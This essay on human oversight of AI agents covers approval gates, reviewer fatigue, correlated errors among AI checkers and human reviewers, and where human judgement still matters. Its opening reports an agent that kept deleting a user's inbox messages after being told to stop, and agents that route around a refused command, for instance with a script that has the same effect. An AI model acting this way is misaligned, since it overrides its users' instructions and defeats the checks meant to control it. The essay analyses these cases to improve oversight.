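A person who notices the danger still has to be able to prevent it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

A real approval gate does stop the particular command, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gave The Register an example in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. An agent told to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. If it finds that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to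 do so. Brandwine's team got much better results by explaining to the agent that deleting the database would disrupt the live service.

Clicking "no" without comment gives the agent no reason for the refusal. Suppose the overnight pipeline's engineer refuses a command that would delete a table of customer records. The agent then writes a short script that has the same effect and asks to run it. The new prompt shows only the script's name, so it looks less harmful than the original command. Each refusal may bring another prompt, and she has to judge every one correctly. Limiting what the agent's account can do to the database is much more dependable, because the limit applies to every method the agent might use, including those she is never shown.

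### When the delay is worth it

Checking an AI's work partway through a task can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied tasks in which an early mistake spoils every later step. They calculated when to interrupt by weighing the time a check takes against the time people need to find a mistake, correct it and redo what followed. Among 48 participants, checks at the calculated points cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. But one participant in an earlier round said they would rather do the task alone than check every step.

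On long tasks the interruptions add up. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. How much that matters depends on what a missed danger would cost. For a single action, the value of a gate is

**p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·B**

where *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *d* is the chance that the person stops it if it is, and *L* is the loss if it gets through. The cost of one review is *c*. The chance that the person wrongly blocks a harmless action is *f*, and *B* is the cost of doing so. The formula assumes that a refusal works and prevents the whole loss, which flatters the gate.

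In the overnight pipeline, 1 percent of the 600 daily changes are still faulty after passing the checkers. We assume that an engineer's time costs $2 a minute, a wrong block costs $50 in rework, and the average fault costs $500 to fix. A quick approval takes 15 seconds, or $0.50 of an engineer's time. We set *d* to the testers' 13.6 percent. Developers refuse 3 percent of prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless, so we set *f* to 3 percent.

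- The gate saves 0.01 × 0.136 × $500 = $0.68 per change.
- It costs $0.50 in review time and 0.99 × 0.03 × $50 = $1.49 in wrong blocks.

The company loses about $1.30 on each change, or nearly $800 a day. A careful ten-minute review costs $20. If it catches 60 percent of the faults and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the sound changes, it saves $3 per change and costs about $25, including the cost of the wrongly blocked changes. Reviewing every change this way would lose the company about $13,000 a day.

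The answer depends heavily on *L*, the average cost of a fault. With these numbers, quick approval is worthwhile when *L* is above about $1,460, and careful review is better above about $4,950. A faulty change to the customer database might cost $100,000. Carefully reviewing such a change is worth about $575, compared with $134 for quick approval. If six of the night's 600 changes touch the database, reviewing them takes an hour. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes like these.

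The weakest number here is the 60 percent, which is a guess. The danger rate will also change. If better checkers cut *p* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a fault has to cause about ten times as much loss before either kind of gate is worthwhile. The formula also leaves open whose losses to count. At the lender, most of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, who may lose a house. A lender that counts only its own money may therefore conclude that nobody should review refusals.

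### Asking too often

The formula treats each action separately and assumes that *d* is fixed. If *d* falls as prompts accumulate, each extra prompt makes the others less useful. If *d* is the 5 percent that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, quick approval in the pipeline wouldn't pay for itself until the average fault cost nearly $4,000.

In Turan's simulation, an automated guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones go ahead and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the chance is 50 percent at the fiftieth review and 20 percent from the sixty-fifth onwards.

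Escalating more actions leaves fewer for the guard to miss but tires the reviewer sooner, so escalating only some of them is safest. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalates 64 percent of actions and lets 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when escalating everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting escalates 72 percent of actions and lets 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 percent when escalating everything.

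No human reviewer took part, and Turan says the peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The failure rates are high partly because two thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous by Turan's labels.

The result also holds only if the guard can at least roughly tell risky actions from safe ones. If its scores were random, escalating everything would be best even in this model, because a tired reviewer who catches a fifth of the dangerous actions is better than no reviewer. A company that wants to escalate less should first find out how well its guard makes this distinction.

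The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent at their freshest. For people like them, saving attention can't help much on its own. Yan's experiment also suggests this. Before the simulated day began, one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group approved 67 percent of the prompts that concerned overreach, compared with 40 percent for people who had to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

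It is unclear why the rule-writing group approved more. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but the groups also didn't see exactly the same prompts, and Yan later added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case the result doesn't contradict Turan's model. Even so, it does not support the idea that people become careful when there are fewer prompts.

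### Bad gates and careful review

Brandwine concludes that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He says people asked to approve one agent action after another do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

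According to The Next Web, Amazon instead relies on fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Each agent has its own identity, and the log records who it acted for. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does. Fatigue doesn't weaken these limits as it can weaken human review, but by the same account none of them is foolproof.

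Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from much the same evidence. They blame the way companies design approval, because the systems display their processing in their own terms and leave the person to make sense of it. They want developers to add pauses at well-chosen moments and screens that help people regain their understanding of the situation. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues partly supports them, since people scrutinised the same kind of request far more when they could see what lay behind it. In Wu's survey, developers who read the line-by-line record of code changes were also less likely to approve the most sensitive actions without checking them, though they may just be more careful people.

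The two positions are closer than they sound. A company can give up on routine permission prompts and still have senior engineers review AI-assisted changes, because examining a whole change is a different job from approving dozens of commands in an afternoon. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes outages at Amazon that internal documents linked to a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. It still added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

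Brandwine is right about people clicking through prompts. Anthropic's study, the users' settings and the survey all indicate that people catch little when they face a stream of brief prompts. The classifier is clearly the better choice, as Willison (2026) accepts, while noting that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. This evidence doesn't show how well careful review works, because Anthropic compared its classifier with testers clicking through prompts, not with an engineer who had ten minutes, the full change and a reason to worry. Mitchell and colleagues can fairly say that nobody has shown careful review to fail, but nobody has shown that it works on rare dangers either. In an experiment where half the requests were unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best approval screen.

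A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad changes. The owner of the overnight pipeline could slip one known-bad database change into the review queue each week, blocked from ever taking effect, and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refused only two in 20 weeks, they would be doing about as well as Anthropic's testers, and the hour a day would be better spent on tightening database permissions.

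## Shared errors and the value of different kinds of reviewer

A reviewer who catches few faults is still worth having if every other checker misses those faults. This is probably the best remaining argument for using people as checkers, because they aren't language models and so should make different errors.

People often make this argument in terms of diversity, which can mean several things. Two checkers can have independent errors, meaning that when one misses a fault, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. A group can have a wide range of ideas, so that it comes up with more solutions. Or its members can differ in values and experience, so that they disagree about what a good result is and worry about different people.

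Reviewers can differ in their backgrounds, proposals, mistakes or standards, and an argument for one kind of difference doesn't prove the case for the others. Two engineers who grew up on different continents and vote for opposing parties may both forget that a network call needs a timeout. Ten agents may all misread the same log and still suggest ten different repairs for an empty export file. Two loan checkers may make unrelated mistakes while agreeing on who deserves a loan.

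### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of faulty changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. In general, if each has a miss rate of *m*, the chance that both miss a fault is

**m² + ρm(1 − m)**

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The first part of the formula is what independence would give, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With *m* at 10 percent and ρ at 0.5, the total is 5.5 percent, so 55 of every 1,000 faulty changes get past both checkers instead of 10. Once the first checker has missed a fault, the second has a 55 percent chance of missing it as well.

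A related formula applies to a panel whose judgements someone averages. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, *n* reviewers are worth only

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent ones. Ten reviewers at ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them will ever count as more than two.

A company can estimate ρ by planting known faults. If it plants 200 and two checkers each miss 20, independent checkers would both miss about two of the same faults. If both miss the same 11, ρ is 0.5.

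### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers worried about shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two are right, so the method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

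In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

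Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Given each program's failure rate, independent errors would have caused two or more programs to fail together on only about 126 tests.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. One part of the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. At least two programmers handled only one of those cases. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, since the common faults Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of this type of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

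Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes there even when they work separately. They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If so, the faults that survive the early checks in a long chain are disproportionately those that the later checks will also miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it fails altogether. Cost used to be the other obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting again.

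### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent at random. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

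These percentages describe only cases where both models are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. They matter most when models vote, since two models with the same wrong answer will outvote a third that is right.

Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. If a workflow upgrades its coding agent but keeps an old checker, the checker could therefore start rejecting some of the agent's best work.

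Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge, without an answer key, written answers to 8,707 hard questions. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, getting 51 percent correct while the small Qwen model got 41 percent.

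The favouritism extended beyond models of the same family. Goel and colleagues measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For two equally accurate checkers that can only pass or reject, this measure equals ρ. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared each model only with those from other developers.

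The models in both papers are now old, but the problem persists. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, which by the formula above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

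*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no clear gain from juries on any of seven sets of graded answers. It also examined 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong one. The models may share a blind spot, or the reference grade may sometimes be mistaken and the models right.

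### Buying variety from another model

A company that wants reviewers whose errors are independent might try cheap options before hiring anyone, such as using a checker from a different supplier or giving the same model a different prompt.

Changing the supplier helps somewhat. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about eight points more often if they shared a basic architecture. But models with neither in common still agreed roughly 40 percent of the time when both were wrong. A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

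Even a partly redundant checker can be worth adding. Suppose the overnight pipeline's checkers miss 10 percent of faults, which leaves six faulty changes a day, and the company adds another model that also misses 10 percent. At ρ = 0.5, the added model would catch 45 percent of what the others had missed, or 2.7 faults a day. At $500 a fault, this is worth up to $2.25 for each of the 600 changes, minus the cost of any sound changes it wrongly blocks. A careful human review costs $20 per change, so the added model is the better first purchase unless its false alarms are expensive.

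Changing the prompt looks less promising. Wu and others (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and that neither new prompts nor more randomness solved the problem. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents analysed data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, first without a stated political view and then with an anti-immigration one. Their average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which is no detectable change. Other prompts might do more, but a company that tells one copy of a model to be "sceptical" and another to be "creative" shouldn't assume it has two independent reviewers.

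A checker of a different type may be more useful than another model. A test that runs the code can also give a wrong result, but not because of a persuasive comment in the code. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers, besides duplicating parts, look for ways all the parts could fail together and change the design to remove them.

### Whether people are the missing independent check

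People are also a different kind of checker, so it is reasonable to hope that they will catch what models miss. The study of 1,053 testers provides a direct test of this, because Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic reports how often each side blocked a command that the other allowed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier missed it | Total |
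|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding every tester to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused 13.6 percent of all the commands, so they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Evidently, some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the classifier to detect.

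The correlation itself is small, however. When two checkers have different miss rates, *m₁* and *m₂*, the chance that both miss is

**m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))**

and the table gives a ρ of about 0.09. The main trouble was that the testers caught so little of anything. Had their errors been fully independent, they would still have raised detection only to 90.5 percent. Being different from the model is of little use to a reviewer who approves 86 percent of dangerous commands.

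Attentive experts might do much better, partly because of their skill, but they may also have information that isn't available to the classifier. The developer who typed "clean up the PR" knew whether she meant to allow overwriting the shared history, while the classifier had to infer this. The testers had much less of this information because somebody else had set their task.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues similarly found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the context of the case did. Suppose an engineer who knows her system well would catch 60 percent of dangerous commands, and that her errors are unrelated to the classifier's. She would then stop about 70 of the 116 and bring detection to nearly 96 percent. The 60 percent is still a guess, but the comparison suggests that she should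 review the cases that depend on facts outside the workflow, such as which customer has a contract that forbids downtime.

### When the expert sees the agent's answer first

An expert's knowledge provides an independent check only if it affects her decision. A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* casts doubt on whether it does.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task to complete with Claude Code's help. The analysts had to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end it. They faced four choices of method, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost, how to compare the farms, which farms to include,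 and whether large farms should count for more.

Both options were defensible each time. A secret coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was told not to distort the data and to switch options if the evidence clearly favoured the other one.

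The analysts went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But its leanings on the four choices of method predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61 percent. The agent therefore influenced the conclusion mainly through earlier technical choices.

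Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall which options they had picked, and over half felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. But when they explained those choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An auditor who read the explanations would probably conclude that an independent expert had reached the same view as the agent.

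None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes, because no option was wrong. Following a reasonable suggestion did no harm, and they might have resisted a bad one. The sample was small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, the gap between 86 and 50 percent is much too large to be explained by chance.

The trial does show how easily reviewers can lose their independence. Suppose ten analysts in one company use the same model, which leans the same way for everyone. Each follows it 86 percent of the time, and without it they would have split evenly. The correlation between any two analysts' answers is then (0.86 − 0.14)², or about 0.52, so the ten count as 1.8 independent analysts. In the trial, separate coin flips set the leanings of each participant's agent, so the leanings could cancel out across the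 group. People who all use the same commercial product don't have that protection.

People may not allow for this when they combine an AI system's view with their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent even though the two overlapped. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, so people don't always defer to AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid such errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by the AI. In a workflow, this would mean sending selected cases to a reviewer who hasn't read the agent's verdict, or who has at least recorded her own view before reading it.

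### Different ideas and different values

Independent errors matter when a question has a right answer. When people are coming up with ideas, the problem is duplication, since ten people who think of the same good slogan haven't made a mistake but have given the company only one slogan.

Models seem to offer a narrower range of ideas than people. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. This may hardly matter for the overnight pipeline, which needs only one repair that works. It matters more in a workflow that proposes research projects or new products, because nobody can select an idea that never came up. This is a reason to ask people for ideas at the start, before they have read the agent's list, but it doesn't support having them approve code.

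Differences in values can also lead researchers to different results. The immigration data came from an earlier project in which many teams of researchers analysed the same question. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reports that a later reanalysis found the researchers' attitudes to immigration were a major reason their results differed, because those attitudes were linked to the methods they chose.

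This is a drawback of using people when the goal is accurate results, and it seems to be an advantage that the agents were unaffected by a prompted opinion. But the disagreement showed that the answer depended on contestable choices, which someone who ran one agent a hundred times might never have noticed. Similarly, a panel with varied backgrounds at the lender might be no better than anyone else at spotting a misread bank statement, but might be more likely to ask why a gap in employment counts against a parent who stayed at home.

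### The applicant whom every lender refuses

When errors harm people, it also matters whether the same person suffers all of them. Suppose every lender in a town wrongly refuses 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid. If the lenders' errors are independent, such an applicant who tries three lenders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If all the lenders use the same model and the same data, the chance is 1 in 10, and trying more lenders doesn't help.

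Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Each lender has the same error rate in both towns, so no lender could discover the difference from its own records, and somebody would have to compare refusals across lenders. Kim and colleagues note that laws such as New York City's require companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that there has been little analysis of how errors overlap across firms.

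One simulation used real CVs and job descriptions, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. When all firms used the same model, the figure was necessarily 75 percent, since they all picked the same people. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every exclusion was necessarily an error.

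Monoculture can also harm the firms, a prediction that Kim and colleagues trace to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), among others. If firms judge applicants separately, a strong candidate whom one firm overlooks can still be hired by another, but if they share a model, they all overlook her. In the simulation, firms that used language models did worst when they all used the same one. They did best with the newest model from each AI company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

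A single shared model also benefited applicants in some ways. Those who got offers tended to get several, so they could choose the job they liked best. Sending out many applications also became less of an advantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

These benefits carry over poorly to loans. In the simulated job market, each firm had one position to fill, so a job that one applicant missed could go to another. A lender that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower needn't lend the money to anyone else, and the refused applicant gains nothing from other people having a choice of offers.

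Human loan officers would break up a monoculture only if they judged differently from the model and from each other. Officers who shared a prejudice would reject the same people, and officers who read the model's score first might repeat its rejections. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts needs a person who will check where those debts came from, and a second lender that buys its data from a different source.

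## Human judgement where no check settles the answer

OpenAI's coding agents call a person only when they decide that a task needs judgement. "Judgement" covers at least four things. An engineer who reads a log and concludes that a disk has failed is judging a fact that somebody could check. If she stops a release because she remembers a promise to a customer, she is using knowledge that nobody gave the system. If she drops a fruitless line of investigation for a better one, she is using skill to choose what to try. A manager who rules that large exports should run slowly rather than stop at 10,000 rows is using authority to decide what the company wants.

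Some of these reasons for keeping a person will last longer than others. Better models can take over verdicts and skilled choices, and better records can supply missing knowledge. Neither improvement gives a system the manager's authority, though a workflow may need her input far less often than people assume.

### Verdicts on facts

For a checkable fact, the best judge is the person or AI system that makes the fewest serious mistakes. A common compromise is to have a person and an AI system decide together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between given options, while the few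 experiments on creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI, but made the result worse where the AI was better.

Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the average is mostly of historical interest. The last finding matters more, because models have since overtaken people on many tasks. If the pattern still holds, a human partner now makes the results on those tasks worse. In nearly all the experiments, however, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. A workflow can avoid that arrangement by settling most cases automatically and sending the rest to a person, but this works only if somebody knows which cases people are better at.

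### Knowledge that nobody gave the system

Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it is running effectively doesn't exist for it. That includes decisions in a chat thread, documents stored elsewhere and things people remember but haven't written down. His team therefore moves such knowledge to where the agents work. If engineers agree in a chat on how to structure the code, somebody has to write the decision into the repository, just as a new colleague who joined three months later would need it in writing. The team also writes its taste into the documentation, then into its automatic rules if the agents still get it wrong.

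The team first wrote everything down in one large instruction file, which crowded out the task, made every instruction look equally important and soon went out of date. The team now gives agents a table of contents of about 100 lines, and a separate agent searches the documents for outdated passages.

Once the promise to the customer is in a file, the workflow no longer depends on the engineer's memory, so no single fact is a lasting reason to keep a person. But companies keep making new promises, and an agent can't ask about one it has no reason to suspect exists. A company could record every meeting and phone call so that its agents miss fewer of these promises, though its staff and customers might reasonably object. Until then, it needs people who know roughly what the workflow is doing and will notice when something they have heard is relevant to it.

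The people who know the relevant facts may not work for the company. If a loan applicant's file contains somebody else's debts, he knows they aren't his, but the clerk reviewing the decision to refuse him does not. Automatically sending him a list of the debts to confirm or dispute would help him more than a careful review by a clerk who never contacted him.

### Skill in choosing what to try

Researchers often call this skill taste. *TastyBench* divides it into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to pursue it. People's advantage over AI in the tactical part has shrunk quickly, and on some tasks it has disappeared.

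In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and people eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The participants, human or model, only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

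Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40. The plausible range for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, and even the low end is above parity. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

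The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified, but there was none in the experts' submissions either.

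TasteVal gives everyone a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score in view.

Anthropic compared AI models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. It used 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher using Claude had taken a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026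 won 64 percent.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because it deliberately chose moments where the researcher could have made a better decision. A human colleague might also have improved on most of those decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because every model faced the same situations, though the judge may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

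People seem to have a clearer lead in judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human experts and 50 percent for guessing. But the researchers' preferences were the standard, so a model with better taste than theirs would have lost marks wherever it disagreed with them. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

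Whole research projects provide better evidence of what models still lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started in much the same directions as the authors, then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

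Those agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an estimated 84 percent of the best experts' efficiency in TasteVal. A model can therefore come close to an expert at choosing experiments that raise a visible score and still fail badly at deciding what would answer the question.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. Two projects can't show a trend. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Newer models may also do better. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, which should show whether the gap is closing. For now, companies have good reason to let skilled people choose the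 problems and abandon the dead ends, but they should check whether this still holds as models improve.

### Authority to decide what to aim for

The argument from authority rests on the premise that some choices remain open even when all the facts are known, so it doesn't depend on people being good at anything. For example, no fact about the code determines whether large exports should be slow or capped. One option may keep more customers, but that fact settles the choice only for a company that has already decided to judge by the number of customers rather than, say, the needs of the few who export huge files.

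The next premise is that somebody has the right to make such a choice. At the software company, this is probably the owner or a manager she has appointed. But someone with that right can still choose wrongly. A lender may be entitled to set its own lending policy and still set an unjust one, and the applicants may have a claim to some say in it.

The argument also depends on the premise that being able to predict a decision doesn't give the predictor the right to make it. A polling company that forecast every election perfectly would still have no right to appoint the government. The premise seems hard to deny for elections, where voting is meant to give people power as well as to discover what they want, but it's less obvious whether it matters for a decision about an export button.

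If all three premises are true, a workflow may settle such choices only when the person entitled to make them has already made them or delegated them. This doesn't require a person in every run. The manager can delegate thousands of choices in one sentence, provided she can find out how the workflow is making them and take them back. The argument therefore gives little support to approving commands one at a time, and more to asking people about plans, which Claude Code's users reject far more often than individual commands.

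### A system that predicts every choice

If the owner installed a system that correctly predicted her every choice, it would choose between two possible repairs as she would have after as much thought as she cared to give the decision. Would she still have a reason to choose for herself?

She has hardly any in the case of the export button. The customers get the same repair whether or not she makes the choice, and delegating it frees her evening. Most people are glad to have someone else settle routine matters, and choosing has no obvious value here apart from its result.

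Other choices matter partly because of who makes them. If the system sent a marriage proposal for the owner, on the day and in the words she would have chosen, she still wouldn't have proposed to anyone. In a milder business example, customers could reasonably think less of an apology for an outage if they learned that nobody at the company had decided to make it, even if the owner would have written the same words.

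A system that perfectly predicted her choices would also reproduce her mistakes. She might prefer it to predict what she would choose if she were better informed, more patient or kinder. These versions of her may disagree, and she has reason to decide for herself which one the system should follow, because that decision sets the standard for all the other decisions.

Now suppose somebody locks the system so that its owner can't overrule it. The system never makes a mistake, so she would never want to overrule it, and the lock doesn't change what happens. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kindly master isn't free, because the good treatment depends on the master's goodwill. By similar reasoning, the locked system gives the owner everything she would choose but takes away her control. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see no loss in the thought experiment,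 but even that person should want the unlocked version in practice, because nobody could know that the system would go on being right.

It would also be hard to establish that the system was right. The owner would have to make some choices without seeing its predictions, because the predictions could otherwise influence those choices. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, coin flips set the agent's leanings. An agent that predicted analysts would follow its own recommendation would have been right 86 percent of the time, without any information about their preferences.

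### What a refused applicant can ask for

The owner can hand over her own choices, but a loan applicant never agreed to let the lender's system decide about him. Suppose the system refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and the loan officers it replaced refused 100. If one of the 50 asks for reasons from someone who can change the decision, does the lender owe him that, apart from any legal right he has?

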